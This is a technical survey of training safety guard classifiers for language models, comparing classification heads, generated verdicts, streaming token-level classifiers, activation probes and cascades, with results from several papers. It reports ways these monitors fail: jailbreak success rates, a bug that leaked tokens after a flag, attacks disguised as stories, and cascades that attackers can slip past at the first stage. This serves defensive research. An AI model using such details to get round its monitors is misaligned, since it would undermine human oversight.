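The test labels also fit the task poorly, because they describe the prompts, while the guards classify the responses. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the label is still "harmful", so a guard that correctly classifies the refusal as safe is marked wrong.

Starting both designs from the same model removes some of these differences. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's LLaMA-2-7B in *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning*. They trained one version with a classification head and another to write the name of the correct category, both on ordinary text classification tasks.

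| Task | Number of classes | Accuracy with a head | Accuracy with a generated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 96.7% | 92.0% |
| Sentiment (SST5) | 5 | 62.3% | 43.4% |
| Financial tweets | 3 | 91.9% | 68.7% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 95.4% | 52.4% |

The 43-point gap on news topics is too large to attribute to the design. A 13-billion-parameter chat model from the same family scored 59.4% without any training on the task, so the fine-tuned model's 52.4% suggests something went wrong in its training or in how the researchers read its answers.

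*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) used the same news dataset with newer models and did not find the same large gap. Generated labels were 91.3% to 92.8% accurate. Classification heads were 91.5% to 92.9% accurate, apart from one failed run at 23.9%.

Unequal tuning may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues report tuning the learning rate for the head but not for the model that wrote labels. That model's rate was 2.5 times as high, and it trained for a fixed number of steps, equal to about 7 passes through the news data and 19 through SST5. They also report only one result per task, so their figures don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

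### Heads and generated labels on patents

Yousefiramandi and Cooney mainly studied patents. In one dataset, each patent belongs to one of five categories, while in the other it can belong to several of 14. The table shows F1 scores for five models they trained both ways. The scores for the heads use the larger of the two LoRA sizes they tried.

| Base model | One category: head | One category: generated | Several categories: head | Several categories: generated |
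|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.604 | 0.800 | 0.602 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.779 | 0.805 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.772 | 0.819 |

Each design wins five of the ten comparisons. Yousefiramandi and Cooney emphasize that heads match or beat generated labels when each patent has one category, but they call this advantage "not statistically certified". Their tests gave p-values of 0.24 and 0.51, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The tests also compared a head on a Llama model with generated labels from larger Mistral models, so both the base model and the design changed.

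The training also differed. The models that generated labels used LoRA matrices with an inner dimension of 64, compared with 8 or 16 for the heads. They trained for 5 epochs, while the heads could train for up to 20, with early stopping and the best epoch kept.

Results also varied widely between runs. When the researchers repeated one head's training on the patents with several categories, its F1 was 0.858 instead of 0.785, a larger difference than most of the gaps in the table.

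Some classification heads failed completely. With Llama 3.2 3B, this happened in one of four runs on the first dataset and three of four on the second. The failed heads gave almost random answers, always chose the most common category, or chose no category. The reported averages leave these runs out, which makes the heads look more reliable than they were. These failures are further evidence that a model with a classification head can still collapse.

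Generated labels had a different weakness, which was sensitivity to the answer format. On the patents with several categories, Mistral 7B had an F1 of 0.84 when it wrote its answer as a structured list, but only 0.26 when it used letters for the categories. The software couldn't parse many of the lettered answers. This problem should matter less for a guard that gives a one-word verdict.

### One decoder with two outputs

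Alderete and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. Most of them work at Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring AI models. They used Ettin, a matched encoder and decoder with about 400 million parameters each. Both models have 28 layers, the same tokenizer and the same two trillion tokens of training data. They differ in that the encoder lets each token draw on later text and was pretrained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one.

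The task was to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. In training, every guard made one pass through the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, in batches of 16 (1,818 steps). The test used 1,709 other prompts from the same collection. The researchers had removed test prompts that also appeared in the training data, including 34 with conflicting labels.

They trained the decoder with three kinds of output: a classification head, a generated verdict, and a generated verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder can't write a reason, so they trained it only with a head. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and repeated each combination with 15 random seeds, or 9 when the guard wrote reasons. They fixed their main analysis plans before the runs, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

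| Model and output | Balanced accuracy with LoRA | Balanced accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, generated verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| Encoder, classification head | 82.6% | 84.6% |

Replacing the decoder's classification head with a generated verdict raised balanced accuracy by 0.67 points with LoRA and 0.57 with full fine-tuning. Both changes are too small for a study of this size to detect reliably, so the designs could still differ. With LoRA, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.8-point advantage for the head to a 2.1-point advantage for the generated verdict. With full fine-tuning, it runs from 0.3 points in favor of the head to 1.4 in favor of the verdict.

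Alderete and colleagues had expected the generated verdict to be harder to learn with LoRA, which left the vocabulary head fixed. Keeping that head fixed made little difference, which fits the earlier derivation that the two-word score works much like the output of a classification head.

The classification head still had an extra layer with about a million weights, and the generative guards received a short instruction with each prompt. The guards also read only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, while the heads read the first 256. But limiting the comparison to prompts that both could read in full changed the differences between the designs by less than 0.4 points.

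The generated verdict may improve faster at first than the classification head. After 4,000 examples, it scored 75.6% with LoRA and 76.6% with full fine-tuning, compared with 73.0% and 73.7% for the head. One explanation is that the pretrained output vectors were a better starting point than the head's random weights, although the decoder's balanced accuracy before training was only 48%, about the same as guessing. Alderete and colleagues treat the early scores as descriptive, but they cite earlier work in which generated answers also had an advantage that shrank as the training data grew.

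### Do small models benefit more from a head?

Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, compared the two designs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same LoRA setup for both and tested them on five collections of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and science. The table averages the differences over the five collections.

| Model size | Average advantage of the head | Collections with a significant difference |
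|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1 points | 4 of 5 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.1 points | 2 of 5 |
| 4 billion | −0.2 points | 0 of 5 |
| 8 billion | −0.6 points | 0 of 5 |

The classification head helped the smallest models most, and its advantage disappeared by four billion parameters. The significance tests compare the answers of finished models, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

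This advantage may not carry over to guards. Sood and Savelka joined the question to each possible answer and had the head score these texts one at a time. The generative model was given all the answers in one prompt and had to produce the letter of the correct one. A small model might do worse because it is poor at matching letters to answers, which a guard that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't have to do. In the safety study, the head showed no advantage even though the decoder was smaller than any of these Qwen models.

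They also found that a model can lose much of its accuracy if a developer reads its answer differently than in training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with a head answered 90.8% of the questions correctly on HellaSwag, which asks how a described situation continues. Accuracy fell to 59.2% when they instead used the original vocabulary head to measure how likely each continuation was. The four-billion-parameter model trained to produce a letter fell from 93.9% to 68.3% when they scored it by likelihood too. For a fair comparison, researchers should read each design's verdict from the output it was trained to produce.

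### An encoder or a decoder

The choice between an encoder and a decoder mattered more than the choice of output. With full fine-tuning, the encoder scored 3.9 points higher in balanced accuracy than the decoder with a head (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 4.4). With LoRA, the lead was about 4.6 points. The lead was larger early in training, at 7.4 points after 4,000 examples with full fine-tuning.

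The encoder's lead could come from its access to later text or from its different pretraining task. Alderete and colleagues can't separate these explanations because Ettin's two models differ in both.

Small encoders can also be much faster than large decoders. In the patent study, an encoder with 149 million parameters classified about 93 patents per second, compared with 1.9 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a classification head. Most of that difference probably comes from model size.

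Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained the encoder to reproduce the Llama model's probabilities, to get some of the larger model's accuracy at the smaller one's speed. On patents with one category, the encoder's F1 was 0.845, compared with 0.873 for the Llama model and 0.852 for the same encoder trained directly on the labels. Learning from the larger model therefore brought no visible gain. On patents with several categories, the encoder scored 0.851 after learning from the Llama model and 0.806 without it. These figures come from different sets of runs, so the gain is uncertain.

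### Learning rate can matter more than design

In the safety study, full fine-tuning initially looked better than LoRA, leading by 2 to 3 points among the guards without written reasons. Alderete and colleagues had taken both learning rates from earlier research, so they then tested six rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation data.

LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. Its balanced accuracy on the validation data was 86.9% at a quarter of the original rate, 83.6% at the original rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning stayed between 83.2% and 86.8% over the same range. When the researchers repeated the main test with the best rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The two methods were equivalent within the two-point margin that the researchers had set in advance.

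They didn't run the same search on the decoder. Halving LoRA's rate raised the generated verdict's score from 78.7% to 80.4%, a gain more than twice the 0.67-point difference between the verdict and the head. The head might have improved as much or more with a different rate, so the small difference at the original rates doesn't show which design would do better after careful tuning.

### Training on a reason after the verdict

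Training the guard to explain its verdict improved results more than any other change to the decoder's output. Alderete and colleagues gave Ministral 3 8B, a chat model from Mistral, each training prompt and its correct label, and asked for a one-sentence reason. For a question about local traffic, the model wrote that the user wanted information to help plan a journey. They then trained the guard to produce the verdict followed by this reason.

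With LoRA, training the guard to give a reason after its verdict raised balanced accuracy by 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.4. With full fine-tuning, the gain was 1.3 points, too small to detect reliably. Because the reason follows the verdict, it can't change the verdict in use and can help only through training. The same is true of the critiques that Wen and colleagues added to Llama Guard 3's verdicts. A developer who needs only the verdict can stop the guard after the first word and save the computation needed to generate the rest.

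To find out why reasons help, the researchers retrained the LoRA guard with other sentences in their place.

| Sentence after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
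| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The repeated sentence was as long as an average reason but didn't improve accuracy, so extra length alone doesn't help. The guard learned the sentence within a few hundred steps. After that, the sentence added almost nothing to the loss, so it had almost no influence on the weights.

Surprisingly, reasons taken from other prompts kept 42% of the gain, or 60% if those prompts had the same label. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the reason matching its prompt. Mismatched reasons keep the loss high throughout training because the guard can't predict them. Perhaps LoRA benefits from the continued weight updates, but the researchers didn't test this.

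The 4.0-point gain may be partly due to an unsuitable learning rate for the verdict-only guard. When that guard is trained at half the original rate, the guard with reasons leads by only 2.3 points, and the researchers didn't tune the rate for the guard with reasons. The results for the substitute sentences are also less certain than they appear in the table. Those runs used a later version of the software, and a systematic shift of between 0.15 and 0.46 points would change the conclusions about them.

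### Small trained guards and a larger prompted model

Alderete and colleagues also gave Ministral 3 8B a short instruction to answer "unsafe" if a prompt requested harmful content and "safe" otherwise. This model received no training on the task, but it is about 20 times as large as the trained guards. The table shows its results beside the range for all eight trained versions.

| Test | Measure | Prompted 8B model | Trained 400M guards |
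|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Balanced accuracy | 76.8% | 78.0–84.6% |
| ToxicChat, real user prompts | Balanced accuracy | 80.2% | 75.4–86.3% |
| WildJailbreak, synthetic prompts, many of them adversarial | Balanced accuracy | 77.7% | 54.5–69.6% |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts | Share flagged | 2.6% | 27.1–66.0% |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts | Share flagged | 94.7% | 72.4–93.0% |

The trained guards did better on Aegis 2.0, the source of their training data. But among the versions with a classification head, only the fully fine-tuned encoder was clearly ahead of the larger model, by 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 12.1). The interval is wide because the larger model's score depends on how the researchers word its instructions.

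On WildJailbreak, the larger model beat every trained guard by at least 8 points. It also made far fewer mistakes on OR-Bench's prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request for a film scene in which a scientist carries out hypothetical experiments safely and ethically. It caught more of OR-Bench's harmful prompts than any trained guard did, so it didn't avoid those mistakes by rarely flagging anything.

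These results don't show that prompting is better than training. The larger model comes from a different family and might have seen some of the test data during pretraining. Its size alone could explain much of its advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

Small guards can also fail on familiar prompts when only the formatting changes. Putting the Aegis 2.0 test prompts in capital letters reduced the trained guards' balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points. Guards that had learned to write reasons lost the least, and the fully fine-tuned decoder with a classification head lost the most.

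### Why a new threshold wouldn't close the gap

A guard that flags too many harmless prompts might only need a higher threshold. Alderete and colleagues checked this for the versions with classification heads by measuring ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. For the larger model, they computed it from the logits of the two verdict words.

| Test | ROC-AUC of the prompted 8B model | ROC-AUC of the four guards with heads |
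|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.871–0.927 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.835–0.925 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.560–0.773 |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.653–0.918 |

Outside Aegis 2.0, every head ranked the prompts worse than the larger model did. On WildJailbreak, the weakest head scored the harmful prompt higher in only 56% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Raising its threshold would remove some false flags but also many correct ones, because its scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap so much.

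The researchers also set each head's threshold so that the head caught the same share of harmful prompts as the larger model. On OR-Bench, the heads then flagged 30% to 87% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.65% for the larger model. On WildJailbreak, they flagged 20% to 50%, compared with 4.85%.

The results on ToxicChat were closer. The fully fine-tuned encoder flagged 4.4% of the harmless prompts and the larger model 6.9%. But this comparison counts each case where the larger model gave no readable verdict as an error. With those cases excluded, the encoder flagged 6.4% and the larger model 3.9%.

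The researchers saved only the words the generative guards produced, not the logits or the trained weights, so no one can tell from their data whether these guards ranked prompts better or worse than those with classification heads. The near tie between the two designs applies only to verdicts at the default threshold.

### The missing test with rare harm

In the safety study, 59.1% of the training prompts were unsafe. A guard that learned only this base rate would label every prompt unsafe, which is the opposite of the collapse in the running example.

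Both designs flagged too many harmless prompts. With full fine-tuning, the decoder flagged 53% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts with a classification head and 46% with a generated verdict. With LoRA, it flagged 62% with a head and 66% with a generated verdict. These rates typically varied by 15 to 18 points between training runs, so neither design clearly flags more harmless prompts than the other.

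None of these studies trained the same model with both designs on data where harm is rare. Mishra and colleagues used realistic data, but each design had a different base model, so Llama Guard 3's lead doesn't show which design is better.

A direct test would be to train one decoder both ways on their corpus, with several random seeds and a separate learning-rate search for each design. The researchers would need to save the logits as well as the verdicts to compare the rankings. The corpus's test set has about 249 harmful exchanges, enough to reveal a guard that has stopped flagging but too few to detect a one-point difference in recall.

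## How are classifiers trained to judge a response while it is being written?

A guard that checks a response during generation has to produce a new score every few words, but its training examples usually have one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful response opens with two harmless sentences, those sentences count as harmful too. To deal with this, some developers change how much each position counts in the loss, and others work out a separate label for each token.

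### One label for every prefix

A *prefix* is the part of an exchange up to a certain token. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and two models begin with the same explanation of how routers encrypt traffic. One then lists steps for breaking in, while the other suggests asking the neighbour for the password. The first exchange is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless".

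During the shared opening, the guard receives the same input in both cases, so it must give both the same probability of harm, *q*. The combined cross-entropy at each position is −ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the guard towards a 50% probability of harm on text that contains nothing harmful.

The best score for a prefix is the share of training exchanges starting with it that turn out to be harmful. This is a sensible forecast of the whole exchange, but it doesn't show whether the text so far is harmful. Balancing the training data helps a guard that never flags, but it makes this problem worse. If half the examples are harmful, every uninformative opening scores 50%, compared with 3.66% for the running example's data.

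False flags also add up over a response. In the tests described in *NExT-Guard* (2026), a response counts as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. A guard that wrongly triggers at 0.01% of positions would flag 3% of harmless 300-token responses if its errors were independent. Errors usually cluster at neighbouring positions, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 0.01%.

Decoders are well suited to scoring unfinished responses because each hidden state depends only on the text so far. One pass through a response gives a score for every prefix, and the classifier can update the score after each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) replaced its predecessor's generated label with a linear classification head because generating a label after every token would have multiplied the computation by the label's length.

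### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system used both designs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the prompt classifier as a generative guard. For the output classifier, they added a linear head to a language model so that it could score each token as it arrived. The output classifier's loss for one response is

*λ* × (next-token loss) + the sum over all positions of the cross-entropy between the score and the response's label.

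The next-token loss keeps the model in practice at predicting text, and *λ* controls how much that counts.

They then replaced the score at each position with the highest score so far. If the head gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the loss uses 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the classifier works in use, because a response can't resume after the classifier stops it.

Using the highest score also reduces the problem with shared openings. Suppose the opening has 50 tokens and each continuation has 150. In the harmless response, training penalizes a high score in the opening at all 200 positions if no later score exceeds it. In the harmful response, the opening's score matters at only 50 positions, because the later scores are higher. The best score for the opening then falls from 0.5 to 50 / (50 + 200), or 0.2.

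Training on the highest score so far can be unstable because only the highest-scoring position gets corrected. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the ordinary scores and gradually shifted to the highest score so far, finishing three-quarters of the way through training.

An early version of the system withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 (an increase of 0.38 percentage points) and raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

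A streaming classifier also depends on the software around it. During testing, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

### Giving more weight to the positions that look harmful

For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues developed a *linear probe*, a linear classifier whose input is the internal activations of a model that is already running, in this case the chat model. At each token, the probe joins the hidden states from all the chat model's layers into one vector, multiplies it by a trained weight vector and adds a constant. The result is a logit, *z*ₜ, where *t* is the token's position.

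The probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard with four billion parameters. But a developer who replaces the chat model has to train a new probe, because the new model's activations will be different.

They made two changes to ordinary training. The first was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

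*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Averaging the logits over 16 tokens keeps one odd token from causing a flag. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have −4, the average is −3.25, while a passage whose tokens all have a logit of 2 still averages 2. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

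The second change was to weight each position's loss by how harmful that position looks to the probe. The weight is

*w*ₜ = *e*^(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ *e*^(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*),

where the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange that have a full 16-token average. The loss for the exchange is then

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × (cross-entropy at position *t*).

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. If *τ* were near zero, only the highest-scoring position would count, and if it were very large, all positions would count equally.

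The table shows these formulas applied to three positions, first in a harmful exchange and then in a harmless one with the same scores.

| Position | Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −3 | 0.6% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle | −1 | 4.7% | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| End | 2 | 94.6% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Plain average | | | 1.50 | 0.83 |
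| Weighted loss | | | 0.20 | 2.03 |

For the harmful exchange, the plain average loss comes mostly from the probe's low score on the opening, even though that score is right. The opening contributes almost nothing to the weighted loss. For the harmless exchange, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and weighting more than doubles the loss.

This weighting can teach the probe to give a low score to an opening that appears in both a harmful and a harmless exchange. Suppose the opening, the harmful continuation and the harmless continuation each take up one position, with logits of 0, 4 and −4. The opening then has a weight of 1.8% in the harmful exchange and 98.2% in the harmless one. With the weights held fixed, training pushes the opening's score towards "harmless" about 55 times as strongly as towards "harmful".

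A position's weight in the loss depends on how its logit compares with the others in the same exchange. Suppose the probe misses a harmful exchange, with logits of −5, −4 and −2. The last position still has 84% of the weight, so training raises the score of the most suspicious part. At the start of training, when the logits are all similar, the weighted loss is close to a plain average over positions.

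These position weights add up to 1 within each exchange, so unlike class weights, they don't give the 366 harmful exchanges in the running example more influence against the 9,634 harmless ones. A developer who also wants to correct that imbalance can weight the positions first, then multiply the exchange's whole loss by a class weight.

### What each change contributed

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges, none of them in the training data, in which human testers had tried to get information about weapons. The researchers set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then measured how often attacks succeeded.

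Averaging the logits and weighting the loss each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. This combination also beat the first generation's method of using the highest score so far, with or without the gradual shift. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all the layers, and more succeeded against probes that used fewer. The full probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one about three times as large, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

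The test counts an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, even if the model has already produced some harmful text. The actual success rate of attacks may therefore be higher.

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their logits worked better than using either alone. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more, and combining them helped less.

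### From the probe to the deployed system

The final system is a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier decides what an expensive one should check. The probe scores every exchange during generation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final logit is

0.55 × (probe's logit) + 0.45 × (classifier's logit).

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh a suspicious probe.

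Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Out of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 would go to the second stage and five would be flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives different results from the one in the published proceedings because it describes an earlier cascade, whose first stage was a small separate classifier instead of a probe. That cascade refused 0.036% of traffic and reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, compared with the single classifier that checks each response together with its prompt. The final system, described in the proceedings, refused 0.05% of traffic and reduced compute by a factor of about 40 against the same baseline.

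| System | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe cut the cascade's computation by a factor of about eight, but the refusal rate rose slightly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

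That post also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's rate, reported as 0.38% in 2025. But in the table, the newer implementation of the older design has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third.

The security results are less certain than the savings in compute. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the cascade without a probe. Because they found only one, the final system's true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, so these tests don't show that adding the probe made the system safer.

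### Finding the token where harm begins

A developer can correct the labels instead of changing the loss. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen Team corrected the labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of their guard that checks text as it is generated.

For each prefix of a harmful response, several language models write continuations. The generative version of Qwen3Guard then classifies the completed responses. If it labels at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix passes the first test.

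This test alone would label some harmless openings as unsafe. After "Here is how to get into your neighbour's Wi-Fi:", most continuations might be harmful, but the opening contains no instructions yet. A larger Qwen model therefore also classifies the prefix by its content alone. The boundary is the first token at which both tests indicate harm. That token and all later ones get the response's original label, and all earlier tokens are labelled safe.

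The guard has separate classification heads for prompts and responses, both attached to the final hidden state. The response loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all tokens. The heads also learn the category of harm, but only from tokens labeled unsafe or controversial. In use, the guard flags a response only after two consecutive tokens score as unsafe or controversial, so a single odd token doesn't stop the response.

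*Predict, Don't React* (2026) also uses continuations but trains a linear head to forecast the risk. The 50% score on a shared opening can be correct as a forecast. A guard trained this way can stop a response before anything harmful appears, but it may also stop some responses that would have stayed harmless.

#### The same developer's two designs

The table compares the average F1 of the Qwen Team's two versions on English test sets.

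| Model size | Prompts: generative | Prompts: streaming | Responses: generative | Responses: streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| 4 billion | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| 8 billion | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.811 |

The streaming version scores about two to three points lower on responses. The Qwen Team attributes this to the limited context during generation. Limited context can't explain the smaller gaps on prompts, because both versions process the whole prompt before classifying it. The two versions were also trained on different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a classification head.

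These averages again use the better mode for each dataset, which inflates both versions' scores. The gap can be larger in other languages. On one multilingual set of prompts, the smallest model's average F1 was 0.748 for the generative version and 0.644 for the streaming one.

Annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses to test how quickly the streaming guard detects harm. The guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. On 569 examples that also included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected harm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

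The Qwen Team also compared how long each version takes to monitor a growing response. They gave the generative guard the whole response again after every 32 new tokens. For a 640-token response, the generative guard processes 6,720 response tokens, while the streaming guard processes each token once. The comparison overstates the advantage of streaming if the software can reuse the generative guard's earlier computation. Anthropic relies on this kind of reuse when its larger classifier checks a response in batches.

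### A classification head on the chat model

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that has to process the whole conversation itself. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by attaching a small classification network to the chat model's final hidden states, alongside the head that predicts the next token.

They give every token its response's label at first, then refine the labels during training. For each class, they keep a *prototype*, a running average of the hidden states that the classifier most confidently puts in that class. A token's new label combines its old label with a score based on how well its hidden state matches each prototype:

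new label = *σ* × old label + (1 − *σ*) × prototype score.

Suppose the word "the" starts with an unsafe label of 1 because it appears in a harmful response. If its prototype score is 0.2 and *σ* is 0.9, the first update lowers its label to 0.92, and later updates move it closer to 0.2. Because *σ* falls during training, the prototypes have more influence later. The total loss combines this token loss with ordinary cross-entropy at the last token of the prompt and of the response.

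ShieldHead, using Gemma 2 9B as the chat model and WildGuard's training data, had an average F1 of 0.793 on prompts and 0.843 on responses. A version of WildGuard based on the same Gemma model scored 0.771 and 0.829. This suggests that a small network can match a fully separate guard, although WildGuard did better on BeaverTails, scoring 0.820 to ShieldHead's 0.800.

ShieldHead's main advantage is speed. It adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 milliseconds that a Llama model with eight billion parameters takes to produce a token. ShieldHead has about 1.1% as many parameters as Llama Guard.

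The evidence that ShieldHead finds the right tokens is weaker. Xuan and colleagues had annotators label 2,694 tokens from 30 exchanges, and the annotators marked 1,745 of those tokens unsafe. ShieldHead's F1 was 0.847, but calling every token unsafe would have scored about 0.786. The gap in accuracy was wider, at 78% compared with 65%.

F1 scores from different papers can't always be compared, even when the test has the same name. On SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 scores 0.874 in the ShieldHead paper and 0.452 in the Qwen report. The two teams probably used different examples or labels.

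### How much of the chat model a guard can reuse

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several options between the extremes of a linear probe and a complete separate guard. The study covered only prompts and used about 70,000 synthetic training examples, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons.

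One probe averages the activations over the whole prompt. Another uses the same trained weights, but at test time it keeps a running average of the token scores and takes the highest value that average reaches. A third adds a question about harm to the end of the prompt and uses only the activations at the last token. The researchers also retrained the chat model's last layer to answer "harmful" or "not", which reuses the computation from all the layers below. Retraining more layers, up to 16, did not clearly improve results further.

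| Method | Approximate cost (chat model = 100%) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 0.1% | Below a separate guard costing 0.6% |
| Highest running average | 0.1% | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
| Added question | 3% | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with a guard costing 25% |

The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't disclose the architecture of its largest model. To measure performance, the researchers averaged recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving more weight to the lower rates.

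Averaging the logits over the whole prompt works badly on long inputs because the other tokens dilute a short suspicious passage. If 20 suspicious tokens have a logit of 6 and the other 1,980 have −2, the average is −1.92. A running average still responds to the suspicious passage.

They also tested cascades in which the second stage was a classifier as large as the chat model. If the first stage uses 0.1% of the chat model's compute and sends 5% of harmless traffic to the second stage, the cascade uses 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or 5.1%, of the chat model's compute. With either the running-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, compute fell by more than a factor of ten with little loss in performance.

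Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage removed some of the large classifier's false flags. But an attacker who gets past the first stage never faces the second. The researchers didn't test any of these methods against people specifically trying to defeat them, so the results may not hold under such attacks.

### Long prompts and a language model as backup

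Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also studied probes on prompts, this time to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on short and very long ones, some approaching a million tokens.

How the token scores were combined had a large effect. Besides simple averages, the researchers tried *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token. Their preferred probe computes this weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

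| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Preferred probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

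The weighted error covers more tests than the table shows. It gives false flags on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks.

Averaging scores hid almost all the attacks in long prompts. Taking the highest running average found them, but harmless text then had many more chances to score high. The preferred probe avoided most errors of both kinds. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.4%, but its training required 22 times the resources.

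The preferred probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much to run as the language models, but it is worse at recognizing disguised requests. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash handles the cases in between. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score never decides the outcome alone, because the second classifier also contributes to the final score.

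When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower error than either classifier alone. Cascades that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash could be slightly more accurate than Flash. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost savings are much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

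## What can fail even when the validation score looks good?

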